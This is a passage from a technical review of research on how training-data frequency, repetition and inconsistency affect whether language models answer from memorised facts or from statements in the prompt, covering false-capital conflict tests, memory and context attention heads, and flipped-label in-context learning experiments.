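If α is 0.5, doubling the penalty quadruples the training needed. More urns raise the penalty and bring the two strategies' predictions closer together, so N* grows faster than D. The same amount of training data can therefore favour different strategies, depending on how many urns it covers. Training on a thousand sequences from each of ten urns favours memorising more than training on ten sequences from each of a thousand urns does.

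With only those three fitted numbers per task, the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs. On a linear-regression task, for example, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula captured as a weaker penalty for complexity. The tests covered small tasks with two clear strategies. Compressed file size is also only a rough guide to how hard something is for a transformer to learn.

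Variety may delay memorising for reasons besides a preference for simplicity. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by random rules, varying the number of rules. Each rule sets the probabilities of the next symbol given the current one. With few rules, the network went straight to memorising them. Above one threshold, it first learned to work out the rule from the prompt and only later memorised the rules. Above a second, higher threshold, it seemed to keep generalising however long training lasted. Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between the circuits for the two strategies, and the second to the network's limited capacity to represent the rules.

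### The synthetic-biography experiments

Neither theory shows which features of ordinary text lead a language model to use both its memory and its prompt. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this by writing their own training text. They invented 50,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university and major, and described every person in several paraphrased paragraphs. They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on different versions of this corpus.

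The researchers ran three tests throughout training. In the recall test, they asked about people from the training data without giving any context. In the reading test, they supplied paragraphs about three people absent from the training data and asked about one of them. In the conflict test, they supplied a paragraph that gave wrong details about a person from the training data. All the test questions used wordings that did not appear in training, so the model could not answer them just by repeating a memorised sentence.

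When each document mentioned a person's details only once, the model learned to recall them but never learned to read them from the prompt. Kim and colleagues then put two paraphrased paragraphs about each of three people into every document, in shuffled order. The model can only recall a birth date at its first mention, but at the second it can also read the date from the earlier paragraph. With this repetition, the model learned to read details from the prompt before it learned to recall them.

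With three people in one document, the model could not succeed by copying whichever birth date it had just seen. *Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on examples with context, also finds that contrast within the context separates real in-context learning from indiscriminate copying.

The model trained with repetition relied too much on the prompt. In the conflict test it consistently gave the prompt's answer, even though it assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.998 without a misleading prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced details in the earlier paragraph with random ones. A replacement rate of 1% was enough to reverse the preference once recall had become reliable. Their explanation, which matches the gating theory, is that if copying is right only 99% of the time, a model that recalls a fact more accurately than that does better to ignore the copy.

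But the inconsistency also lowered the model's performance on the reading test, even though it had nothing to recall about people who weren't in its training data. During training, the model's attention shifted from the details in the prompt to the person's name. Kim and colleagues suggest that the circuits for reading the prompt decayed because training no longer reinforced them.

The remedy was to make some people much more common than others. In the skewed corpus, a person's frequency was proportional to 1 divided by their rank, so the most common 5% of people received about 74% of the mentions and the rarest 5% received less than 0.5%. The model could not rely on recall for the rare people, and this kept its ability to read from the prompt alive. The final accuracies on the reading test were:

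| Rate of inconsistency | All people equally frequent | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When the training data combined repetition, 1% inconsistency and skew, the model's choice between its memory and a conflicting prompt depended on how often the person appeared in training. It came to favour its memory for the most common 5% of people but kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%, even in some cases where it could have recalled the right answer.

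Skew produced this balance only when the corpus also contained inconsistency. When the skewed corpus had none, the model followed the context in 69.5% of cases for people who appeared often in training, and gave the remembered answer in 19.5%. With 1% inconsistency, it followed the context in 1.75% of cases and gave the remembered answer in 97%. These people appeared equally often in both corpora, so the difference came from how reliable the training documents were.

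A much weaker skew caused the reading ability to decay, and a much stronger one prevented the model from developing recall because most people appeared too rarely. Recall also failed to develop in an unskewed corpus with 100,000 people, probably because the network was too small to store them all. Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced use of both sources needs all three properties. They added the properties one at a time and did not test every combination, though inconsistency within a document would be impossible without some repetition.

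### The same shift in real pretraining

Kim and colleagues looked for the same sequence in Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. They tested recall with the capitals of real countries, reading from the prompt with 100 invented countries and capitals, and conflict with false capitals for real countries. As before, the models learned to read from the prompt before they learned to recall, and in conflicts they came to rely less on the prompt and more on memory. This shift went further in larger models. Olmo-7B, another open model, developed in a similar way.

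These results are correlational, since nobody varied the repetition, inconsistency or skew in the real training data. The preferences may also depend on the prompt's format, as they did in the tests of Pythia-2.8B when the plant-cell passage was moved.

Further training can also reverse the preference. By the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered capital in 87% of conflicts and the prompt's capital in 5%. After post-training on a collection of instructions and responses, the figures were 18% and 78%. In Olmo-7B, the rate of giving the prompt's capital rose from 39% to 72%. A model can therefore retain a fact that was very frequent in pretraining and still not use it by default. In their synthetic setting, Kim and colleagues also shifted the preference in either direction by changing only the rate of inconsistency in the post-training data.

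Post-training adds its own frequency effects. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that ten reward models, which score possible answers during post-training, overvalued more frequent tokens.

### Where counts fall short

If training frequency alone determined a model's output, one could predict that output from counts of the words and phrases in its training data. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the log probabilities that language models gave to words in sentences absent from the training data. They used more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their predictors were how common each word was overall, how often it followed the four words before it, and how similar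 its meaning was to the preceding words. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variance.

That figure comes from early in training, when predictions mostly followed overall word frequency. Afterwards overall frequency mattered less and the four preceding words mattered more, especially in larger models. The models thus moved towards the conditional frequency of the earlier example, but they still gave common words more probability than the preceding words justified. The three measures also explained less of the variance as training went on, though at least half of it in the largest models. Michaelov and colleagues used ordinary sentences without planted conflicts, so their result doesn't show how well counts would predict which of two competing behaviours appears.

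Verbs provide a more direct test, because English often allows two ways of describing a transfer, such as "give the library some books" and "give some books to the library". With "donate", however, speakers nearly always use the form with "to", and "donate the library some books" sounds wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested whether models avoid such forms because the verb is common in general or because another form with the same meaning is common.

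One study compared 20 verbs that have a dominant rival form with 20 that do not, matched for overall frequency. It measured how much less probable the unusual form was than the usual one under a language model, in bits per word. A gap of one bit means that each word is, on average, half as probable. In Llama 2 7B, the gap was 2.36 bits for the verbs with a rival and 0.91 bits for the others. Overall frequency cannot explain this difference, but conditional frequency can, since the rival form is used in most of the cases where the verb could appear in the unusual one.

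Guo and colleagues then changed the frequencies by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). For ten verbs with a moderate preference, they tripled the frequency of either the usual form or the unusual one. Tripling the usual form widened the gap by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unusual form narrowed it by only 0.29 bits.

A learner that only counted sentences would not behave like this. Tripling either count would move its log odds by the same amount, in opposite directions. Adding a fixed number of new sentences to the existing counts should have a larger effect when they are of the rarer form. For example, with 80 usual sentences and 20 unusual ones, the odds are 4 to 1. Adding 40 usual sentences raises them to 6 to 1, while adding 40 unusual ones lowers them to 1.3 to 1.

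Guo and colleagues suggest that an established form inhibits the competing form, so extra examples of the established form have more effect. They also allow that pretraining may have already favoured the usual form, making it harder to train against, or that the changes may have spread through similar verbs. None of these explanations easily fits the finding that training on equal numbers of both forms narrowed the gap by 0.43 bits, more than training that favoured the unusual form did. The experiment covered only ten target verbs in one small model, so the size of the asymmetry may not carry over to other verbs or models.

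A model can learn a preference without any direct examples of it. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, studied the preference for putting the shorter phrase first, as in "gave it to the boy who signed up for class". They trained small models on about 88 million words of text in which they had altered the sentences that describe transfers. When they included every such sentence in both orders, the short-first preference weakened but remained. When they reversed all of these sentences, the preference roughly disappeared instead of reversing. When they removed the sentences, the models still learned to put shorter phrases first.

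The remaining evidence had to come from other kinds of sentence, where shorter phrases also tend to come first. Yao and colleagues confirmed this by reordering phrases throughout the corpus. As they put longer phrases first in more of the text, the models gradually lost their preference for putting shorter phrases first. Counting only examples of the behaviour itself would have missed this influence, because it came from sentences with different verbs and constructions.

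Conditional frequency also fails to predict how strongly a model resists prompts that contradict some facts it has learned. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were more likely to accept a false statement about a fact that never changes than about one that does, and that whether a fact changes predicted resistance to the prompt better than its popularity did. Conditional frequency would suggest the reverse, because training text gives several answers for a fact that changes over time or is in dispute. No single answer then has a very high conditional frequency, so the prompt should override the model's default easily.

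## Remembered facts against statements in the prompt

Capital cities suit conflict experiments because nearly every country has one accepted capital and even fairly small models have learned most of them. In 2023, Yu and colleagues built 62,992 false-capital prompts covering 248 countries. They sorted the prompts into ten equal groups by how often the country or the city appeared in the Pythia models' training text, and compared the answers across the groups.

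Pythia-1.4B gave the remembered capital more often when the country was more common. It was also more likely to repeat a false capital from the prompt when that city was rarely mentioned, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than when it was Beijing. Overall word frequency would suggest the opposite, since common words start out more probable. Perhaps the model associates Beijing so strongly with China that it is less likely to name it as another country's capital, though the experiment did not test this.

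Larger models gave more remembered answers. The increase appeared first for the most common countries, then spread to rarer ones at larger sizes. But the largest model in the study had only 2.8 billion parameters, and every prompt used the same wording.

### Where the frequency effect disappears

In 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They looked for two signs of a frequency effect: a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between a country's frequency and its share of remembered answers, and a gap of at least 5 percentage points in that share between the most common tenth of countries and the rarest tenth. Seventeen models showed both. The three largest models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family showed neither. The table gives the share of remembered answers in six of the models ("Base" marks versions without post-training).

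| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 was trained on a reported 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, and may have stored even rare countries' capitals so firmly that extra mentions no longer matter. Alternatively, the frequency estimates come from a general corpus and may not match Qwen3's training text.

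The smaller Qwen3 models help to judge between these explanations. They were reportedly trained on the same amount of text, and the same frequency estimates predict most of their answers well. This counts against the second explanation, because estimates that matched the training text poorly should predict the smaller models' answers poorly too. The first explanation could still hold if storing facts firmly requires a large network as well as a lot of text.

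But firmly stored facts should also be harder for a prompt to override. Qwen3-14B almost always gave the false capital, so a frequency effect could hardly have appeared in its few remembered answers. Qwen3-Base-14B is a better example because it gave the remembered capital for 21% to 32% of the prompts in every frequency group. An effect could have appeared there, but it did not.

Qwen3-14B's near-zero rate also depended on the prompt's wording. On a set of 2,000 prompts in the original question-and-answer format, the model never preferred the remembered capital. It did so 71% of the time when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", so it had stored the facts. "Of course" may itself be a cue, since writers tend to use it for things their readers already know. Even in Pythia-12B, the choice among five wordings made a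 difference of 90 points, compared with 64 for frequency. The frequency comparison used only the question-and-answer format, so a frequency effect might appear in Qwen3-14B under another wording.

On the capitals task, post-training lowered the share of remembered answers by an average of 10 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 41 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. How often a country appeared in pretraining cannot explain these changes, because each post-trained model is compared with its own base model. But all the models received plain text without the labels that mark a user's message, so the post-trained ones might behave differently in ordinary use.

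### Repeating the false statement

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested repetition by writing the false statement one, two, four or eight times before the question and giving the prompts to the seven Pythia models. With one copy, Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital in 29% of cases. With two copies, every model did so in 85% to 97% of cases, and further copies added little. In Pythia-2.8B, the second copy therefore raised the log odds of preferring the false capital by at least 2.6.

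The last copy was always next to the question, so its recency did not change. The prompt did get longer, and length can matter a great deal in this model, as the passage on plant cells showed. But when the researchers followed the false statement with about 128 tokens of true sentences on other countries' capitals instead of more copies, Pythia-12B's preference for the false capital fell from 51% to 31%. Extra sentences of the same form are therefore not enough to produce the effect of repetition, although a run of true statements may itself cue a true answer.

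According to the belief-dynamics formula, a stronger default should take more copies to overturn. The repetition results are averages over all countries, so they don't show whether France needs more copies than Guinea-Bissau. They also come only from Pythia, where the frequency effect is strong. Nobody has yet reported the same test on the large Qwen3 models, which don't show that effect.

Some of the false statement's influence comes from the mention of the city alone. When the prompt included a statement that the capital was *not* a particular city, such as London, Pythia-160M still preferred that city in 97% of cases, about as often as when the statement was affirmative. The denial did reduce this preference in larger models. Pythia-12B preferred the named city in 51% of cases after an affirmative statement and 9% after a denial. But when the plant-cell passage came between the denial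 and the question, Pythia-2.8B preferred the denied city in 64% of cases.

Repetition also affects newer models with longer passages. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) established the beliefs of six models, then showed each model a plausible passage that contradicted one of its beliefs. They strengthened the passage by explaining the disagreement or by repeating the passage to about the same length. When models had to answer from the passage, repetition helped at least as much as the explanation. When they had to ignore it, repetition seemed to interfere less than the explanation did. The remaining errors with repetition tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often in the prompt.

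Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting statements from invented sources. The models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse this preference. Both statements were in the prompt, so the experiment compares two kinds of salience and does not test training frequency.

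### When the model has already answered

Earlier studies of false statements in prompts seemed to contradict one another. In one, models kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time. In another, they adopted the prompt's answer about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The first study replaced a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that still fitted the original name, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

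The 31-model replication supports this. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the share of answers that matched the prompt rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Qwen3-Base-8B it rose from 39% to 97%. The longer passage also gives the answer more context, so coherence may not be the only cause.

Jeripity Venkata separates three situations, or regimes. In the first, the model receives only a contradicting statement. In the second, its remembered answer is also present. In the third, the prompt names the source the model should use.

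The first two experiments used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first, the prompt gave a false statement, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", and then asked who directed the film. In the second, the model first answered the question without the statement. The next message in the same conversation said that a new source disagreed, gave the false statement and asked again. Across all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time in the first experiment and 85.1% in the second. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.4% and 84.0%.

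The next table shows how often each model followed the false statement for the least and most popular thirds of the subjects, with popularity measured by monthly Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Statement alone: least viewed | Statement alone: most viewed | After answering: least viewed | After answering: most viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
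| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Popularity made little difference before the model had committed to an answer, except in Llama. Afterwards, it mattered in every model except Gemini, where the effect was small and uncertain. Each tenfold increase in page views cut Claude's odds of following the false statement by about 60%.

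Quoting the model's earlier answer in a single message, followed by the false statement, was less effective. GPT-5.5 still followed the statement 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the structure of the conversation explains the difference. But only the two-turn version included a notice that a new source disagreed, so the wording may have contributed too. The two-turn version also makes the remembered answer a cue by putting it in the prompt as the model's own words. A model might keep that answer to stay consistent, as well as because training made it probable.

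Popularity may partly indicate whether the model had learned the fact at all. When the prompt contained no false statement, Claude answered 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62%. For the remaining questions, the false statement competed with a wrong answer or with no clear answer. If models have learned more facts about popular subjects, false statements about those subjects compete with correct answers more often. Jeripity Venkata's main analysis did not control for this.

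Telling the models which source to use had the largest effect. In a separate test with 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false statement almost every time when told to use only the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Popularity still mattered under this second instruction, as Llama followed the false statement for 56% of the least viewed subjects and 27% of the most viewed.

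Such instructions work less well against longer, plausible passages. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, it chose its remembered answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, also had limits. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradicting passages than on passages that agreed with its remembered answer.

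### Page views and training counts

Page views show how often people look something up, which is only a rough guide to how often it appeared in a model's training data. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on English Wikipedia so that they could count mentions directly. They labelled every phrase that referred to a person, place or other entity, including pronouns and nicknames, and recorded when each passage entered training. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer was a better predictor of recall than page views, the count for the subject alone or the count for the answer alone.

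They then tested how easily a prompt could override these facts in their one-billion-parameter model. A prompt might read "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and they counted how often the model continued with "Rome". The model gave the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely occurred together. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' results and is based on a more direct measure of frequency.

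The model also gave the false answer more often when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject in training. Frequent co-occurrence may teach the model some other relation between the two, which then counts against the false one. Many texts mention both France and Rome, for example, but almost none calls Rome the capital of France. If this explanation is right, how often two names appear together can raise or lower the model's resistance to the prompt, depending on what the texts say about them.

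The model's resistance to false statements in the prompt developed during training. At the first saved copy that Gottesman and colleagues tested, the model accepted between 58% and 78% of the false statements, depending on how often the names had occurred together. After about one pass through the data, strongly associated facts became much harder to override. Acceptance of false statements about weakly associated facts fell, partly recovered and fell again by the end of training. The researchers did not add or remove mentions of particular facts, so other differences between common and rare facts could also contribute to the results.

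### Facts that change

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides most of the evidence that changeable facts resist correction. The researchers took static facts from unedited entries in the database Wikidata and temporal facts from entries with several edits. For disputable facts, they looked for wording that editors of controversial Wikipedia articles had changed and then restored. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage. For static and temporal facts, the researchers used both the original passage and a version with a similar but false answer.

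A model counted as persuaded if it gave one answer without the passage and then switched to the passage's answer when the passage was in the prompt. All three models had around 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Static facts | Temporal facts | Disputable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

A passage can fail to persuade a model even when the model drops its original answer. Llama-2 kept its original answer against the passage in 6.2% of static cases and 9.4% of temporal ones. That difference is only 3 points, so most of the 17-point gap in persuasion must have come from other outcomes, such as the model changing to a third answer. The models also answered few of these questions correctly without a passage. Llama-2 got 13% of the static questions and 10% of the temporal ones right, so the answer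 that the passage contradicted was often wrong.

Marjanović and colleagues also found that before the model saw the passage, it gave the passage's answer a lower probability, and so lower log-odds, for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones. This could help explain why conditional frequency seemed to predict the wrong result. A changeable fact's past answers may share most of the probability and leave very little for a new one.

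In Marjanović and colleagues' data, the number of edits predicted persuasion better than popularity did, although all their predictors together explained only 14% of the variance. On the 450 questions about creative works, however, Jeripity Venkata found that page views predicted resistance and edits did not. Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact, while Jeripity Venkata counted edits to the subject's whole entry. A film's entry may change often even though its director never does. Jeripity Venkata suggests that popularity matters more for stable facts and changeability matters more for facts that change, but has not yet tested both kinds together.

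A fact that changes in the world differs from one that a model has learned unreliably. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often their model's answer to a question switched between right and wrong during training. The more often it switched, the more easily a false statement in the prompt overrode the fact after training. An unstable memory therefore seems easier to override, even though facts with a history of edits are harder to correct.

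All these experiments create conflicts on purpose, which may make models look more resistant to statements in the prompt than they are in ordinary use. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* describes a comparison with real documents retrieved to check claims. Those documents rarely conflicted with the model's knowledge, and models rejected them less often than artificial datasets suggest.

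### Memory heads and context heads

Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that favour each answer. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logits, so researchers can convert the total after any layer into a provisional prediction. Fouilhé and colleagues did this and found that the remembered and prompted capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested.

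The same method works for a single attention head. Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads added to the logits of the remembered capital and the false one. The difference between these two amounts is roughly how far the head's direct output shifts the log odds between the two answers. They called heads that consistently added more to the remembered answer memory heads, and those that added more to the prompt's answer in-context heads (later work calls them context heads).

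They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, a value they had chosen using a small sample of prompts. Across the full set, the model gave the answer stated in the prompt 86% of the time, up from 26%, and the remembered answer 4% of the time, down from 43%. (The paper's abstract gives 88% instead of 86%.) The frequency effect also disappeared, so the model followed the prompt about as often for common countries as for rare ones.

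The multiplier was negative, so the intervention reversed the head's contribution rather than weakening it. This result shows that one head can control the answer, but not that it normally does. Moving the model towards memory was much harder, as strengthening the memory head raised remembered answers only from 43% to about 50%. The head mainly promoted geographical words. The same adjustment failed on a broader set of facts about companies, people and dates, where the model gave fewer answers from both memory and the prompt.

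A head's role can also depend on the form of the conflict. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off heads one at a time in Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the conflict came from a single false sentence. When it came from a coherent false passage, removing either of two of these heads lowered that probability. Removing one of the two raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

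Removing more heads did not always help more. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Taking out the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing early heads alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently. Their method, JuICE, therefore runs the model twice. In the first run, which is undisturbed, it records the outputs of a few heads that help in every type of conflict. In the second, it adds scaled copies of those outputs. JuICE worked better than earlier methods in most of their tests, whether the aim was to favour memory or the prompt.

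*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied a much smaller component called an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next words. These neurons write mainly in directions that the output layer does not use. But the network rescales the combined output of its components before making its prediction, so a large value in those directions shrinks everything else. This changes the entropy while largely preserving the ranking of the words.

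Tighidet and colleagues fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, at their average values. When the model had originally given neither the remembered answer nor the prompt's, it switched to the prompt's answer in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons instead. They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. But when the model had originally given the remembered answer, it switched in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. A small effect makes sense because the test always took the most probable word, and these neurons rarely change which word that is. In two of the five models, Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, more than 7% of the random sets of neurons changed the answers at least as often as the entropy neurons did.

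## Flipped labels and correct answers that are rare in text

A false statement about a capital contradicts a single fact. A prompt can also contradict the meaning of a word such as "positive", which training text uses in much the same way whatever the subject. Researchers do this with demonstrations that use two labels the wrong way round:

> Review: A warm and funny film. Label: negative
>
> Review: Two hours of my life wasted. Label: positive
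>
> Review: The best cast in years. Label:

The usual meaning of the words favours "positive" as the next label, while the demonstrations favour "negative".

Researchers usually score the answers by the ordinary meaning of the labels, so "positive" counts as correct here. A model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its normal accuracy, say 90%, while a model that is merely confused by them drops to about 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two labels. To score well below 50%, a model has to tell good reviews from bad ones and consistently give the opposite label. If it reversed every answer, it would score 10%. Accuracy below chance therefore shows that the prompt has overridden the usual meaning.

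### The difference between small and large models

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this test on six tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions. They gave each model 16 demonstrations per label and flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model followed most but not all of the flipped labels. Smaller models changed little and often stayed above 50% even with every label flipped.

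Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a word's meaning emerges with scale. But with all labels flipped, none of the four GPT-3 models had accuracy clearly below 50%, and the largest has 175 billion parameters. The paper counts that model as "small" because it behaved like the smaller ones, so the classification can't support a claim about size. Google's PaLM models are a cleaner test, since the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters differ only in size. Their accuracy with flipped labels went as low as 31%.

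*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same difference by size in both base and chat models. It treats the flipped labels as noise. A larger model follows a deliberate reversal more readily, but mistaken labels will also mislead it more easily.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested models as large as Llama 2 70B. The large models' agreement with flipped labels rose well above chance and then levelled off. Even in the longest prompts, their predictions were less certain than with ordinary labels. A true ceiling would contradict the belief-dynamics formula, in which evidence keeps growing with every demonstration. But slow growth can look like a ceiling in a short prompt. Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula fitted a flipped-label task well, and that this task took many more demonstrations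 than personas did.

Small models also respond somewhat to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) replaced each correct answer with a particular wrong one throughout the prompt. Models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters got better at giving the replacement as the number of examples grew. Scale may therefore affect how much a given number of examples changes a model's answers, rather than whether they change at all.

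### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. No Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even with every label flipped. Instruction tuning had made the models less likely to use a label against its meaning.

Instruction tuning had not made the models worse at learning from demonstrations in general. When Wei and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 percentage points higher than PaLM-8B. These labels have no relevant meaning, so a model can learn which one goes with which kind of review only from the demonstrations. The comparison suggests that Flan-PaLM could learn such a rule but did not apply it when it contradicted the usual meanings of the labels.

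In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) used arbitrary labels as a remedy. They removed the instructions from 22 data sets, replaced the labels with random numbers, words or strings of letters from a set of about 30,000, and fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts with two to ten demonstrations per label. The meaning of a label never helped the model predict it, so the training rewarded only what the model learned from the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues' synthetic biographies had a similar effect when they included people too rare to memorise.

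For the flipped-label test, Wei, Hou and colleagues also reversed the scoring, so high accuracy meant following the prompt. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion and 34.0 in the 540-billion, although the tuning data contained no flipped labels. The tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as the original PaLM models, or better. But their average accuracy was still not significantly above chance, and only some data sets showed a clear reversal. The smallest model also lost 6.3 points on ordinary tasks with instructions and meaningful labels.

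Training on the reversed task can also work better than prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but with "yes" and "no" swapped. Fine-tuning on prompts that contained demonstrations did much better than demonstrations alone, which did badly.

### Can a small model adopt inverted labels?

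Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that demonstrations cannot make small models reverse labels. Eight open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, classified film reviews, paraphrases, hate speech, news topics and logical relations between sentences, with up to eight demonstrations. Krishna Kumar measured how often the models' answers matched the true label, their own answers without demonstrations, and the label implied by the inverted demonstrations.

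On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correctly labelled demonstrations and 47.4% with eight whose labels were inverted. The other 52.6% of its answers matched the inverted labels, so it had lost its usual behaviour without clearly adopting the new one. Inverted demonstrations could also strengthen the usual behaviour. They raised the model's accuracy at recognising duplicate questions from 40.6% to 71.6%, perhaps because they made the kind of task clearer.

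The study's main measure, the "semantic override rate", was zero in every test because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, which always differ. Even a model that followed the inverted labels perfectly would score zero.

The accuracy figures are more informative, but they do not show that small models can never adopt inverted labels. One inverted demonstration lowered the Llama model's accuracy on film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40, so more demonstrations might have lowered it further. The original flipped-label study by Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations for a two-label task. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment, which supported the labels' usual meaning.

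Small models easily ignore a label's usual meaning when they can copy a label from the prompt instead. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. No model chose "dog" over "cat" more than 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B preferred "dog" in 42% of cases when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but never when all eight were. When Liu used five nonsense words as labels instead, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

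Reversing two labels requires more than copying, because the model has to connect each label with the opposite kind of review. Small models may therefore struggle partly because that connection is hard to learn from a few examples, as well as because their default is strong.

### Two opposing pulls

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured the two influences separately in four sizes of Qwen3. They gave each model twelve demonstrations of a distinction, such as animals versus food, once with the natural labels and once with them swapped. They recorded the log odds of the label the demonstrations supported.

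With natural labels, the demonstrations and the meaning of the words favour the same answer, so the measurement is R + P, where R is the effect of the demonstrations and P is the effect of meaning. Exchanging the labels makes them favour opposite answers, so the measurement becomes R − P. Half the sum of the two measurements is R, and half the difference is P.

| Parameters | Pull of the demonstrations (R) | Pull of word meaning (P) | Log odds of following flipped labels (R − P) |
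|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

The smallest model is almost evenly divided, while log odds of 1.05 correspond to a 74% probability of the flipped label. Both pulls grow with model size, but the pull of the demonstrations grows faster, so larger models in this family follow flipped labels more often even though their default is stronger. But the calculation would produce an R and a P for any pair of measurements, so it doesn't show that the two influences combine by addition.

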